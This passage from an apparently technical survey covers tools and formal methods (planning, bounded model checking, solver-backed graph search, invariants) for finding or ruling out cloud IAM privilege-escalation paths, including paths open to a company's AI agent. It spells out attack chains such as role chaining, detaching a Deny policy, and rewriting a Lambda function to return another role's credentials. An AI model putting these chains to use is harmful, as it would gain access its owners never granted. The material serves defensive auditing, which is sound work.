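An attack may require several permissions at once. For example, an attacker can hold a bucket's contents to ransom by encrypting the files with a key that the owner doesn't control. This requires permission to write to the bucket and permission to create an encryption key, which may come from different roles. Kazdagli and colleagues' tool, CloudExploit, treats such an attack as a planning problem. A planner takes a starting state, a goal, and a list of actions with preconditions, effects and weights, and looks for the series of actions that reaches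 the goal with the lowest total weight.

CloudExploit writes the problem in PDDL, a standard language for planners, and passes it to the planner Fast Downward. The problem includes steps that pass on or add permissions, as well as actions that carry out an attack. Kazdagli and colleagues define six goals, including ransomware, deleting resources, copying sensitive data to a public bucket and gaining administrator rights.

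In the longest plan described for CloudExploit, a user may assume role_10, role_10 may assume role_13, and role_13 may attach policies to roles. The user ends up with an administrator policy. The plan has six actions but only three AWS requests: assume role_10, assume role_13, and attach the policy to role_10. The other actions, such as choosing which user the attacker controls, send no request to AWS. Most of the plans that CloudExploit found have two or three actions. In one two-action plan, the attacker chooses a user and copies data between buckets. The copy is a single AWS request, so a single-request check would also find it.

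Kazdagli and colleagues ran CloudExploit on the configurations of 14 commercial organisations, leaving out administrators. It found 507 users who could carry out at least one of the six attacks. Nearly every organisation had a user who could mount a ransomware attack, partly because administrators often grant broad access to the encryption service without excluding key creation. Three organisations were open to privilege escalation. In one dataset, CloudExploit correctly found that many users could copy data labelled as sensitive to a public bucket, but the label was misleading because the data were synthetic records for software developers.

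Memory was the main limit. The largest configuration had 64,880 roles and over 12 million permissions, and Fast Downward often ran out of memory while translating a problem, before it began to search. Kazdagli and colleagues therefore split the data by account and, where that wasn't enough, into groups of users. Splitting by account presumably hides paths that cross accounts, which a reviewer is least likely to spot by hand.

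Planning is a good choice when the goal combines several permissions or when some steps should carry a higher penalty than others. For instance, an analyst could penalize noisy steps more heavily to find the attack that is hardest to notice. CloudExploit doesn't yet vary penalties this way and gives every action a penalty of one.

### Bounded model checking

The dept2/Admin path works because the attacker deletes a policy. To represent that, a search has to track which policies are in force after each request. Shevrin and Margalit do this with bounded model checking, which expresses the question "is there a path of k steps?" as one logical formula.

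Let T(s, q, s′) combine the conditions that each step in the formula for Later must meet:

T(s, q, s′) = principal(q) ∈ Held(s) ∧ allowed(s, q) ∧ step(s, q, s′)

The checker makes k copies of this formula, each with its own variables, and joins them so that the end of one step is the start of the next. With Init(s₀) describing the account as it is now, the result is:

Pathₖ = Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, q₁, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, q₂, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, qₖ, sₖ) ∧ Now(sₖ)

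A solver then looks for values that make Pathₖ true. If it finds some, the values of q₁ to qₖ are the attacker's requests, in order. If there are none, no path of exactly k steps exists in the model, and the checker tries k + 1. For dept2/Admin, the formulas for k = 0 to 3 have no solution. At k = 4, the solver finds the four requests that come before the read. Because k grows by one each time, the first path found is the shortest.

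The formula must also describe what each request leaves alone. When an attacker rewrites one role's policy, Shevrin and Margalit include a condition for every other role:

updated′ = updated

The prime marks the value after the request. Without these conditions, the solver could satisfy the formula by dropping a Deny between two steps, even though no request removes it.

An analyst can also leave the starting principal unspecified, and the solver will find one that can reach the target. The analyst can then add a condition that excludes that path and run the solver again to find another, repeating until no paths of that length remain. A security team can use this to list every principal that can reach a bucket by such a path.

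In 2023, Shevrin and Margalit tested the method on a laptop, using data from a large financial institution. They planted paths of one to five steps, counting the final read, in five accounts with 200 to 700 resources each. They ran two versions of the model. One replaced each string with true-or-false variables that record which patterns the string matches, and the other left the strings to the solver.

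| Steps in the planted path | Without string variables | With string variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–6 s | 5–7 s |
| 2 | 5–9 s | 8–28 s |
| 3 | 6–12 s | 20–123 s |
| 4 | 9–23 s | 56–281 s in three accounts, over 1,200 s in two |
| 5 | 14–38 s | Over 1,200 s in all five |

They also planted a two-step path across several accounts and did not specify the starting principal. Without string variables, the checker found the path in 26 seconds for 5 accounts and 389 seconds for 80. With string variables, it timed out at 20 accounts and above.

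These figures come from 2023 hardware and solvers, and they measure the time to find a path that exists. When there is no path, the checker has to rule out each path length in turn, and Shevrin and Margalit give no times for that.

Shevrin and Margalit then gave the tool to a bank's cloud security team, which used it on a test organisation of about 100 accounts. The team asked 141 questions, such as whether an attacker could read objects in a bucket, and the tool found at least one path for 99 of them. About 60% of the paths had a single step, meaning that some principal already had the access, sometimes intentionally. Only two paths had five steps. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing, and say that changing one policy was usually enough to remove most of the paths to a target.

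The search found no paths of up to ten steps for the other 42 questions. This doesn't prove Shevrin and Margalit's claim that the targets were "indeed unreachable". They had removed k-induction, the part of the algorithm that can show that longer paths don't exist either, so each result rules out only paths of up to ten steps that use the actions in the model. The search would miss a chain of a dozen roles, each of which trusts only the one before it, but PMapper's graph search would find it almost immediately.

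Graph search can find paths of any length but misses those that depend on changed policies, while bounded model checking follows policy changes but only to a fixed depth. It makes sense to run graph search on the whole organisation and reserve the model checker for a few important targets, especially those that only a Deny protects from an attacker who may be able to edit policies.

### A Google Cloud study with fixed policies

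Using a model checker doesn't by itself make an analysis about several steps. Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu (2023), in *Model Checking Access Control Policies*, applied a model checker called NuSMV to Google Cloud, where permissions granted on a project also apply to everything inside it. Their model has only two states, Grant and Deny, and the policies never change. The properties they check have this form:

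AG ( (member = m ∧ role = r ∧ permission = p ∧ resource = x) → AF (decision = Grant) )

AG means "in every state the system can reach", and AF means "eventually, whatever happens". The formula is true if a request with these values always ends in a grant.

In the first example, Bob can edit a whole project in Google's messaging service, and Alice can publish to one topic within it. The checker correctly finds that Alice can't publish at the project level, because permissions pass down the hierarchy but not up. It also finds that Alice can't delete the topic. A second example tests a storage bucket with a group of users, and a third tests virtual machines in separate projects.

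All of these are single-request checks. They can catch a role granted too high in the hierarchy, a common and serious mistake. But the model has no step in which Alice impersonates a service account with wider access or edits the project's policy. A Google Cloud counterpart to Shevrin and Margalit's analysis would need to add those actions and let the policies change. Hu and Khurshid say TAC could also work on Google Cloud and Azure with new templates, but they have tested it only on AWS.

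### Searching with part of the configuration

All of these methods require the analyst to have access to every relevant policy. Outside auditors often don't, because customers don't want to reveal how their accounts work. Hu and Khurshid therefore built a second, grey-box version of TAC, in addition to the white-box version that requires full access. The customer discloses some of the entities under anonymous names. TAC then sends the customer queries such as "Does entity 6 have permission 3?", which the customer may answer or decline.

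At the start, every assignment is unknown. When the customer confirms one, TAC propagates it through the graph as in the white-box version and uses the result to choose the next question. For example, asking whether entity 4 has the target permission is useful only if entity 6 has a permission that would let it assume entity 4. TAC chooses questions with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty of one point per question.

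Training grey-box TAC's network took far more examples than the 31 in IAM Vulnerable, the only public benchmark. Hu and Khurshid had a language model write 2,500 configurations, each containing an escalation path, and checked them by hand. They trained the network on 2,000 and kept 500 for testing. Grey-box TAC missed 57% of the paths in the test set with 10 questions and 27% with 100. It needed an average of 19 questions for each path it found.

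On IAM Vulnerable, 20 questions were enough to find all 31 paths, but only 27 questions were possible, so the result on two real configurations from a security startup is more persuasive. Grey-box TAC found the path in each within 60 questions, while PMapper, Pacu (a testing toolkit with 21 built-in escalation patterns) and Cloudsplaining found neither, even with access to the full configuration.

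Grey-box TAC counts only permissions that the customer has confirmed, so when it finds no path, the missing link may be one that the customer declined to discuss. AWSHound, by contrast, treats unknown conditions as favouring the attacker. An auditor can use grey-box TAC to demonstrate a problem, but to put an upper limit on access, the auditor would have to treat every unanswered question as a "yes". A company that checks its own AI agent can usually read its own policies, so it has little reason to use a grey-box method.

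Penetration testers face a related problem when they hold several sets of credentials, none of which can read the whole configuration. *SkyEye* (Nguyen, Ho and To, 2025) describes a tool that combines what each credential can read and adds whatever becomes readable through roles it can assume. The paper tests the tool in 22 scenarios that measure how much of the configuration it uncovers. The tool can collect the input for a path search, but its scores don't measure how many paths such a search would find.

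### What each evaluation counts as a path

Published results for these tools are hard to compare because they count different things.

| Source of the figure | What counts as a detection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, on PMapper | The tool flags a principal that has one known way to escalate | 24 of 31 |
| Hu and Khurshid, on white-box TAC | The tool finds a path to one target permission | 533 of 533 |
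| Kazdagli and colleagues | A user can carry out at least one of six attacks | 507 users |
| Shevrin and Margalit | A question returns at least one series of requests, even if it has only one step | 99 of 141 |
| Datadog Security Labs | At least one open-source tool recognises a set of permissions | 38 of 65 |

Kazdagli and colleagues report that CloudExploit, which looked for six kinds of attack, found far more vulnerable users than PMapper, which looked for only one, in the same 14 organisations. On IAM Vulnerable, which tests only privilege escalation, CloudExploit found 19 of the 31 cases, five fewer than PMapper found in Unit 42's test. The 12 cases it missed depend on AWS services that Kazdagli and colleagues had left out to save memory.

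Published scores for the same tool on the same benchmark can differ. Hu and Khurshid report that PMapper missed nine cases (29%) in IAM Vulnerable, while Unit 42 counted seven. Both report that Pacu missed 10 and Cloudsplaining missed 12. Hu and Khurshid also say that PMapper can't detect credential takeover, code execution or delegation at all. Unit 42's results contradict this, because PMapper found the cases in which an attacker creates an access key for another user, edits an existing function's code, or updates a CloudFormation stack. Hu and Khurshid use the last of these as their example of delegation.

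False alarms get less attention than misses. Every test case in TAC's evaluation contains a real path, so a tool that reported a path in every case would score perfectly. Hu and Khurshid consider misses the only measure that matters because, they say, all the tools they tested report only paths that work. Unit 42, however, found that Cloudsplaining still reported 14 known paths after IAM-Deescalate had closed them with Deny statements, because Cloudsplaining examines each policy separately and didn't account for the new statements.

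The number of paths also depends on how finely a list divides them. Datadog Security Labs lists updating a function's code as one path, and updating the code and then running the function as another, since the first works only if something else runs the function. This distinction is useful in practice because some tools detect only one of the variants. But it also means that a tool's score in such a count can change by several points because of a single AWS service.

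IAM Vulnerable also tests search very little, because its configurations have two entities on average. It mainly tests whether a tool recognises a technique. Recognition matters more on longer paths, because a graph search loses the whole path if a single edge is missing. If the steps of a five-step path were drawn at random from the 31 techniques, PMapper, which recognises 77% of them, would have about a 28% chance of recognising all five. Real paths contain many ordinary role assumptions, which PMapper handles well, so the true figure should be higher. Still, PMapper missed the paths in both of the startup's configurations, and those paths had at least five steps each.

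No published test compares all the main methods on the same accounts. Hu and Khurshid left Shevrin and Margalit's checker out of their evaluation because its code isn't public, and SpecterOps' description of AWSHound gives its speed but no miss rate. A useful comparison would need large configurations with long paths, including some that require the attacker to remove a Deny. It would also need configurations in which a Deny blocks every path, to measure false alarms as well as misses.

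## Using a policy solver to decide the steps of the search

A single wrong edge can make a path search go wrong, and many edges depend on the policies that Zelkova was built to interpret. So one way to combine the two analyses is to have a solver decide whether each step is allowed while a second program follows the steps. Amazon has published several such designs, which differ mainly in what the second program carries over from one step to the next.

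### Security Invariants

AWS makes its own new services pass a security review before launch. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, describe a tool called Security Invariants that takes part in these reviews. It works in four stages:

1. A scanner copies the current configuration of every resource in the accounts under review.
2. The tool turns this snapshot into a graph. The nodes are resources and their attributes, and the edges are relationships, such as one bucket storing its logs in another.
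3. Where a relationship depends on a policy, the tool sends Zelkova a standard question, such as whether the policy allows access from a particular resource. It uses the answer to update the edges.
4. Apache Jena, an open-source program that draws conclusions from facts stored as a graph, runs a query for each security rule.

Xu and colleagues call the graph an ontology model because it also defines the types of things it contains and how they relate. For example, it records that a bucket is a kind of resource.

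Their main example has three roles. R1 may assume R2, R2 may assume R3, and R3 may attach policies to R1. Whoever controls R1 can become an administrator in three requests:

1. R1 assumes R2.
2. R2 assumes R3.
3. R3 attaches an administrator policy to R1.

A single-request check correctly finds that R1 can't attach policies to itself. Each of the three permissions might look reasonable when reviewed on its own, since many accounts have a role that manages the permissions of others. The danger is that together they form a loop. Zelkova establishes the access edges, and Jena finds that they lead from R1 back to R1.

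A role that can choose its own permissions is already a serious finding, so the search can stop there without working out what R1 could do with its new policy. Security Invariants can therefore catch some attacks that change a policy, even though it never updates its graph, provided that the change is the last step that matters.

Security Invariants can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. Xu and colleagues sampled 690 reviews from one such day and found that review time grew roughly in line with the number of resources. Of the 12 reviews they detail, the smallest covered 1,400 resources and took about five minutes, and the slowest covered 457,370 and took a little over 12 hours. Each review applied at least 100 rules.

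The developers of a service must either fix each finding or show why it does no harm, in which case they mark it "Not-Useful". Xu and colleagues put the share of such findings below 7% in their introduction and at 7.0% in their results, where they divide it by reason:

| Why developers marked the finding "Not-Useful" | Share of all findings |
|---|---|
| Another control already removed the risk | 5.2% |
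| The resource was temporary or for testing | 1.7% |
| The tool was wrong | 0.1% |

An error rate of 0.1% is impressive, but it is calculated only from the findings that the tool reported, so it doesn't measure how many paths the tool missed. A tool that reported one real path and missed a thousand would have a "Not-Useful" rate of zero. The rate also covers every kind of rule, including simple ones about encryption and logging, and Xu and colleagues don't give a separate figure for privilege escalation. To measure missed paths, they would have needed accounts in which someone had planted paths or found them all by another method.

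### A design that tracks roles, tags and outside changes

Amazon has also patented a more detailed model of how one role leads to another, in *Compositional reasoning techniques for role reachability analyses in identity systems* (Cook, Rungta and colleagues, 2022; US patent 11,394,661, filed in September 2020). The patent isn't evidence that any AWS product uses the model.

The analysis can run in either direction. It can start from a compromised role and list the roles that an intruder could reach, or start from an administrator role and list everyone who could reach it. Either way, it needs a rule for what counts as one step. Write p for the current role, σ for all the policies, roles and resources, and t for the *transitive* session tags, which carry over when one role assumes another. In slightly simplified notation, (p, σ, t) can lead to (r, σ′, t′) if there is a request context c for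 which all of these hold:

- allowed(σ, (p, sts:AssumeRole, r, c)), where c includes the tags
- t′ ≠ t ⟹ allowed(σ, (p, sts:TagSession, r, c))
- t ⊆ t′
- (σ, σ′) ∈ E

The first condition is the ordinary single-request check. In the patent, this check can consider permissions boundaries, session policies and SCPs as well as the trust policy. The second condition applies when the request adds transitive tags, because AWS requires a separate permission for passing tags. The third keeps a transitive tag, once set, for the rest of the path.

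Each step has its own context c, so most of the context can change between steps. Cook and colleagues give an example in which two trust policies accept requests only from certain network addresses. A user takes on the first role, logs in to a virtual machine with a different address, and takes on the second role from there. An analysis that required one address for the whole path would miss this path. But the caller can't replace transitive tags between steps, so the model has to track them.

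The last condition covers changes made by administrators and other programs, which the formula for Later leaves out. E, the environment model, is the set of changes from σ to σ′ that may happen during a step. The patent gives two extreme versions:

- E = {(σ, σ′) : σ = σ′}, so nothing changes.
- E = {(σ, σ′) : true}, so anything may change.

Suppose Clerk may assume the Helpdesk role, and Auditor's trust policy doesn't admit either of them. Clerk can't reach Auditor if nothing changes. But if anything may change, an administrator could add Helpdesk to Auditor's trust policy during the first step, and Clerk could then reach Auditor. Any principal that can take one step could reach every role this way, so the unrestricted version is useless as a limit. A reviewer would need an E between these two extremes, such as one that lets administrators create roles but not edit Auditor's trust policy.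 The result would then hold only if the administrators kept to those restrictions.

The agent's own policy changes also have to go into E, because the step rule's only action is taking on a role. E compares one configuration with the next and doesn't record which role the agent holds, so it can't allow a policy to change only after the agent has become Editor. It has to allow the change from the beginning or not at all. Allowing it is the cautious choice, though it causes some false alarms.

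For a given pair of roles, the design generates a small program with an assertion that can fail only if the first role can reach the second. A model checker then either proves that the assertion never fails or finds a way to make it fail. Each pair of roles is a separate problem, so many computers can share the work.

However, there may be a great many pairs. Cook and colleagues say that large organisations typically have thousands of accounts and tens of thousands of roles, and 20,000 roles make about 400 million ordered pairs. But roles rarely assume roles in other accounts. The design therefore first builds a graph for each account, using a coarse approximation that may include steps AWS would refuse, and then adds the links between accounts. If the 20,000 roles were spread evenly over 2,000 accounts, the first stage would have only 180,000 pairs to check.

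Tags make it harder to join the graphs. The patent's formula for an account's graph assumes one starting set of tags, but a principal may arrive from another account with different ones. The account's graph could then contain steps that the new tags rule out or lack steps that they allow. The approximation may account for this, but a reviewer would want proof before relying on a "no" answer.

### Two possible steps that don't make a path

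Session tags can break a path even if AWS would allow each of its steps separately. Suppose that Clerk can reach Auditor only through Helpdesk, and that both trust policies depend on a tag named "team":

- Helpdesk admits Clerk if the request passes the tag team=support and marks it as transitive.
- Auditor admits Helpdesk if the request passes the tag team=finance.

Both trust policies also allow sts:TagSession, so the caller may pass the tags.

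| Step | Transitive tags so far | Possible by itself? | Possible on this path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk assumes Helpdesk | None | Yes, with team=support | Yes |
| Helpdesk assumes Auditor | team=support | Yes, with team=finance | No, because "team" is already set |

If the search sends the solver a separate query for each step, the solver finds a suitable context both times and the graph gets both edges. The search then reports that the agent can read the salary files. But the agent can't have a transitive tag with the value "support" and also pass the same tag with the value "finance". In symbols, with c₁ and c₂ for the contexts of the two requests:

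(∃c₁ : step 1 is allowed) ∧ (∃c₂ : step 2 is allowed) does not imply ∃c₁, c₂ : both are allowed in that order

Helpdesk's trust policy requires the team tag to be transitive. According to AWS, session tags don't pass to the next session in a chain by default, so without this requirement the agent could pass team=support as an ordinary tag, become Helpdesk, and then pass team=finance in its next request.

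A later patent, Amazon's *Analysis of role reachability using policy complements* (2023), avoids this false alarm by making each node a role together with its transitive tags. The search would reach (Helpdesk, team=support) and find no edge from there to Auditor. The patent uses a policy comparison service for each step, much as Zelkova compares a policy with a bound. To find out whether role p can assume role r with particular tags, it builds two policies:

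- P is r's trust policy with extra Deny statements that refuse any request with the wrong tags.
- B allows every request except those in which p assumes r.

If P ⟹ B holds, P never allows p to assume r, so the design adds no edge to the graph. Otherwise, the trust policy allows some request with the right tags, and the design also checks that p's own policies don't block that request.

Policies often accept a pattern instead of one value, so a tag could have infinitely many values and the graph infinitely many nodes. The patent handles this by storing the pattern. In its example, a user named Jane can get through three roles if she chooses the right first name:

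| Role to assume | Condition on the tag FirstName | Names that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Begins with "J" | John, Joan, Jane |
| ReadOnly | Contains "an" | Joan, Jane |
| StorageAccess | Ends with "e" | Jane |

The names John and Joan aren't in the patent, but they show how the set shrinks. Jane also needs to pass a last name and an email address that meet similar conditions. If she sets the email address as a transitive tag too early, she can't pass it again when StorageAccess requires it, and AWS refuses the last step.

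The patent suggests keeping only the conditions from the last few steps when a full history would take too much computing power. A search that dropped the condition from Audit might accept a later role that requires a name beginning with "K", even though no name could satisfy both conditions. This error is safe because it can only add paths.

Ordinary (non-transitive) tags may cause a more serious error. The patent treats such a tag as missing from the session it was passed to, so the tag can't help the caller take the next step. But according to AWS's guide, session tags apply to requests made with that session's credentials, whether or not they carry over to the next session. A program that followed the patent literally would miss a path in which an ordinary tag on the ReadOnly session satisfies StorageAccess's trust policy. Amazon has since patented further work on the subject, including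 Kroening, Cook and colleagues (2024), *Analysis of role reachability with transitive tags*.

### A path that opens during the search

The opposite error occurs if the solver decides every edge at the start and the agent then changes a policy. Suppose Auditor's trust policy now lists Helpdesk and requires no tags. Two policies are attached to Helpdesk. One, named NoAudit, denies Helpdesk permission to assume Auditor. The other lets Helpdesk detach policies from itself, but not attach any. The agent can get to Auditor in three requests:

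1. Clerk assumes Helpdesk.
2. Helpdesk detaches NoAudit.
3. Helpdesk assumes Auditor.

For the edge from Helpdesk to Auditor, the solver finds the matching Deny and returns "no". That answer is correct in s₀ and s₁, but the Deny is gone in s₂, the account's state after the second request. The graph search still uses the old answer, so it stops at {Clerk, Helpdesk} and misses the path. A cruder tool that ignored Deny statements would have drawn the edge and found the path by luck.

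Security Invariants works from one snapshot, so it could make this mistake. One of its rules might still flag Helpdesk for editing its own permissions, as in the example with R1, R2 and R3, but only if the rule's author had considered detaching policies as well as attaching them. Cook and colleagues' design misses the path if E allows no changes. Amazon's 2023 patent also assumes a fixed environment. It proposes watching for requests that might change the account and running the analysis again when one occurs. This is sensible for changes by administrators, but on this path the new analysis would start after the agent had detached NoAudit and was one request away from Auditor.

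The search can avoid the error by querying the solver again after every step that changes a policy, but it then needs a separate set of edges for each combination of policies that the agent could produce. A cautious shortcut is to ignore every Deny that the agent can remove, which would take only one more query for each affected edge.

### Service accounts in Google Cloud

Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer can add one step to a single-request check. For a question such as "who can read this bucket?", it normally lists the principals that have the permission themselves. According to Google Cloud, a setting that is off by default makes it run another query for each service account in the results, to find who can impersonate that account. The setting is available through the API and the command line, but not in the web console. Google Cloud's *Analyze allow policies* calls it "a very expensive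 operation" because of the extra queries.

Google's documentation doesn't mention a further round. Both examples in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* involve a single impersonation, in which a user can act as a service account that has access to a folder. Suppose that an AI agent can impersonate service account B, B can impersonate service account C, and C can read the payroll bucket. The main query would find C and the extra query would find B, but the tool, as documented, wouldn't report the agent.

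A reviewer can find the agent by asking who can impersonate B, then repeating the question for each new service account until no more appear. Dhull (2023), in *Detect Transitive Access To Sensitive Google Cloud Resources*, recommends repeating the search in this way and notes that chains can be arbitrarily long. Google Cloud's *Find service accounts with lateral movement permissions* describes a report that lists pairs of service accounts in different projects where one can directly impersonate the other. A reviewer could use these pairs as edges in a graph search, but the report doesn't join them into paths, and it leaves out impersonation within a project.

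Policy Analyzer looks for six permissions that allow impersonation, but Dhull points out that it omits iam.serviceAccounts.setIamPolicy. This permission doesn't itself allow impersonation, but it lets its holder change a service account's policy and grant themselves one of the six. Google's current list still omits it, so even repeated queries can miss a path, for the same reason as a search that never updates its edges. Dhull adds that anyone with a copy of a service account's key can sign in as that account without any of these permissions.

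Policy Analyzer also reads only part of the configuration. It ignores deny policies, so it can report access that Google Cloud would refuse. It can also miss access granted by access control lists on storage buckets, because it doesn't read them. If a reviewer limits a query to one project, the tool leaves out permissions inherited from the folder or organisation above it. A search for what an agent identity (the principal that Google Cloud provides for an AI agent) can access covers only permissions granted to it directly or through four kinds of group. A company that relied on the default query could therefore overlook much of what its agent can reach.

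### Errors to expect from each combination

The table assumes that the solver interprets each policy correctly and that the reviewer has supplied all the relevant policies.

| Combination | What it can miss | What it can wrongly report |
|---|---|---|
| Security Invariants | Paths that open after a policy change, unless a rule looks for that change; steps that its edges and rules don't cover | Paths whose steps need conflicting tags, if its edges don't record tags |
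| Cook and colleagues' design, with no outside changes | Paths that need a policy change or a step other than taking on a role | Steps within an account that the coarse approximation allows but AWS would refuse |
| The same design, with any change allowed | Paths for a principal that can't begin by taking on a role, for example one that starts by replacing a program's code | Nearly every role, for any principal that can take one step |
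| Amazon's 2023 design, with tags in each node | Paths that need a policy change; possibly paths that depend on an ordinary session tag | Paths that break a tag condition from an earlier step |
| A search that queries the solver again after each policy change | Steps whose effects nobody has described; paths beyond any limit on length | Paths whose steps need conflicting tags, unless it also tracks tags |
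| Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer, with impersonation turned on | Chains of two or more impersonations; changes to a service account's policy; stolen keys; access control lists | Access that a deny policy blocks |

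## Proving an upper limit on what an agent's role can obtain

A search that finds no path proves an upper limit on what an agent can obtain only if it has covered paths of every length, including those on which the agent rewrites policies. Instead of following paths, the analyst can use a standard method from program verification and look for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step. If no state that meets this condition allows the protected request, no series of steps of any length can lead to that request.

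### Three formulas

Write Inv(s) for "state s meets the condition". As in bounded model checking, T(s, q, s′) means that the agent can make request q in state s and that the request can lead to state s′. The analyst has to establish three formulas:

- Start: Inv(s₀)
- Step: Inv(s) ∧ T(s, q, s′) ⟹ Inv(s′), for every s, q and s′
- Safe: Inv(s) ⟹ ¬Now(s), for every s

In any series of steps from s₀ to sₙ, s₀ meets the condition by Start. Then s₁ meets it by Step, as does s₂, and so on up to sₙ. Now(sₙ) is therefore false by Safe. This holds for every n, so Later(s₀) is false.

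Step involves only one request, so a solver can test it by searching for a counterexample, meaning values that make Inv(s) ∧ T(s, q, s′) ∧ ¬Inv(s′) true. Bounded model checking needs k copies of T to rule out paths of k steps, while checking an invariant needs only one copy to cover paths of every length.

A single-request check needs policies with known text, but s in Step can be any state that meets the condition, so its policies may have any text the condition permits. The analyst can solve this by choosing a condition that fixes the policies that matter. For example, the condition could guarantee that every role the agent can hold has the same permissions boundary and that the boundary's text never changes. Step then becomes a set of ordinary single-request checks against the boundary, and the solver can ignore whatever the agent has written into the roles' own policies.

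*Automatically Proving Microkernels Free from Privilege Escalation from their Executable* (2020) applies the method to operating-system kernels, where Safe needs no separate proof. Code with full hardware privilege can change any memory location, so it could break any condition that isn't true of every state. If an analyst finds an invariant that isn't true of every state, then no attacker can gain full privilege. Someone reviewing a cloud account still has to prove Safe separately, because an agent could read the payroll bucket without controlling the whole account.

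### A constructed example

In this invented example, the company's agent deploys small programs under a role named agent-deploy. It may create, update and run Lambda functions whose names begin with "agent-", and may create roles with similar names for them. One existing function, agent-nightly, runs as billing-report, a role that can read the payroll bucket.

A single-request check correctly finds that agent-deploy can't read the bucket. A search finds a path with three requests:

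1. agent-deploy replaces the code of agent-nightly.
2. agent-deploy runs agent-nightly, and the new code returns billing-report's credentials.
3. billing-report reads a salary file.

The new code can be very short. Shevrin and Margalit give an example that copies the role's access key, secret key and session token from the function's environment into its response.

Suppose a reviewer wants to prove that the agent can never read the bucket. The reviewer proposes the invariant that every agent-* function runs as a capped agent-* role, meaning one with the permissions boundary AgentCap. The check of Start fails because agent-nightly runs as billing-report. The reviewer has found the fault without searching for a path or working out how an attacker would use it.

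To repair it, an administrator creates a capped role for agent-nightly. If the nightly job needs the salary files, the administrator has to move that part of it to a function with a different kind of name, which the agent can neither change nor run. The administrator also attaches AgentCap to agent-deploy and every other agent-* role. AgentCap contains these rules:

- It allows creating, changing and running agent-* functions, passing agent-* roles to them, and using a bucket named agent-work.
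- It allows creating an agent-* role only if the request sets AgentCap as the new role's boundary. It also allows editing the policies of agent-* roles.
- It denies every action on the payroll bucket, taking on any role outside agent-*, and changing or running any other function.
- It denies removing or replacing any role's boundary, and any change to AgentCap itself.

The rule about new roles follows a pattern that AWS recommends for developers who need to create roles without help from a central team.

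The proposed invariant now holds at the start, but it is too weak to prove the limit. A state in which the agent already holds Auditor's credentials would satisfy it, so Safe fails. Step fails as well, because an uncapped agent-* role might exist that no function uses yet, and the agent could pass that role to a function. A stronger version has four parts:

1. Every agent-* function runs as an agent-* role.
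2. Every agent-* role has AgentCap as its boundary.
3. AgentCap has its original text.
4. The agent holds credentials only for agent-* roles.

The reviewer also needs a list of the steps that can gain a role more permissions. cloud-audit's *IAM Privilege Escalation Detection*, the guide to a scanner for AWS accounts, sorts 25 ways of gaining permissions into six categories. It has no entry for simply taking on a role, creating a role or editing a resource's policy, so the table widens the categories to include these.

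| Check | What would break the proof | Why it can't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A role or function already violates one of the four parts | The administrator has given agent-nightly a new role and capped every agent-* role |
| Editing a permission policy | The agent changes AgentCap | AgentCap denies this, and it still limits any role whose own policy the agent rewrites |
| Obtaining credentials | The agent takes on another kind of role or creates an access key for a user | AgentCap denies taking on such roles and doesn't allow creating keys |
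| Giving a role to a service | An agent-* function gets a role such as billing-report | AgentCap allows the agent to pass only agent-* roles |
| Changing or running code | The agent uses a function to obtain another kind of role | AgentCap denies access to other functions, and agent-* functions have only agent-* roles |
| Creating a role or editing a trust policy | A new agent-* role has no cap | AgentCap allows creation only with the cap |
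| Removing or replacing a boundary | An agent-* role loses its cap | AgentCap denies both |
| Safe | A capped role reads the payroll bucket | AgentCap denies every action on the bucket |

Six kinds of step therefore need eight checks, however long the sequence, while the number of possible sequences grows from 216 for three steps to 7,776 for five. If the reviewer treated each of cloud-audit's 25 methods as a separate kind, there would be 27 checks and 15,625 sequences of three steps. These figures don't predict running times, because a model checker doesn't try each sequence in turn.

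The proof holds only if the list of steps is complete, the agent can't find anyone's credentials in the files it can read, and nobody else changes the account in the meantime (the environment model in Amazon's patent is one way to describe such changes). It rules out only a request to read the bucket. Salary data could still reach the agent in other ways, for example if a payroll program copied figures into agent-work. *Conflux* (2026), which describes a system for preventing privilege escalation, includes a similar warning that a program can obey every access check and still leak information through its outputs or timing.

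### Controls that can hold the limit

Denying agent-deploy access to the payroll bucket wouldn't have stopped the original path, because billing-report made the request to read the file. The company can't deny billing-report access either if its billing depends on that access. A control has to block one of the earlier requests or apply to every role the agent could obtain.

| Control | After the agent takes on another role | Main gap |
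|---|---|---|
| Permissions boundary | The new role's own boundary applies, if it has one | Some grants in resource policies |
| Explicit Deny in a role's own policy | The Deny no longer applies | A principal that may edit the policy can remove it |
| Explicit Deny in the bucket's policy | The Deny applies if it covers the new role | A principal that may edit the bucket's policy can remove it |
| Session policy | A new session begins without it, unless the caller passes it again | Programs that run under other roles |
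| Service control policy (SCP) | It applies if the new role's account is covered | Exempt principals and accounts |
| Resource control policy (RCP) | It still protects the bucket | Exempt resources and principals |

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* shows how a resource policy can allow access that a user's permissions boundary doesn't allow. A user named Nikhil has a boundary that denies every action on a bucket named logs. If the bucket's policy allows Nikhil to write there, AWS still refuses, because an explicit Deny overrides any Allow. The boundary doesn't mention Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and similar data, but Nikhil can still read a secret if the secret's own policy allows him to.

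A grant to one of a role's sessions can bypass the role's boundary in the same way, so AgentCap explicitly denies access to the payroll bucket rather than just omitting it. A reviewer can check this by adding an allow-everything statement to a copy of AgentCap. If a solver finds that the copy still allows no action on the bucket, every action on it is explicitly denied. Leaving out IAM's own actions, such as passing a role or creating an access key, is enough to block them because no resource policy can grant them.

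The same guide shows that a principal can obtain more than its own boundary allows. An administrator, María, lets her colleague Zhang create users as long as each has a boundary named XCompanyBoundaries, and AWS refuses his request when he omits it. Zhang's own boundary doesn't let him use S3, but he can create users who can, and AWS notes that María "effectively trusts Zhang with access to Amazon S3". An upper limit on what Zhang can obtain must therefore include what his own boundary allows and what XCompanyBoundaries allows.

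Even that limit may be too low. Zhang's boundary also lets him create access keys for every user except María, so if the account has a second administrator without a boundary, Zhang can sign in as that person. AWS's example doesn't mention a second administrator, but real accounts often have one. A reviewer trying to prove that every user except María has one of the two boundaries would find this problem when checking Start.

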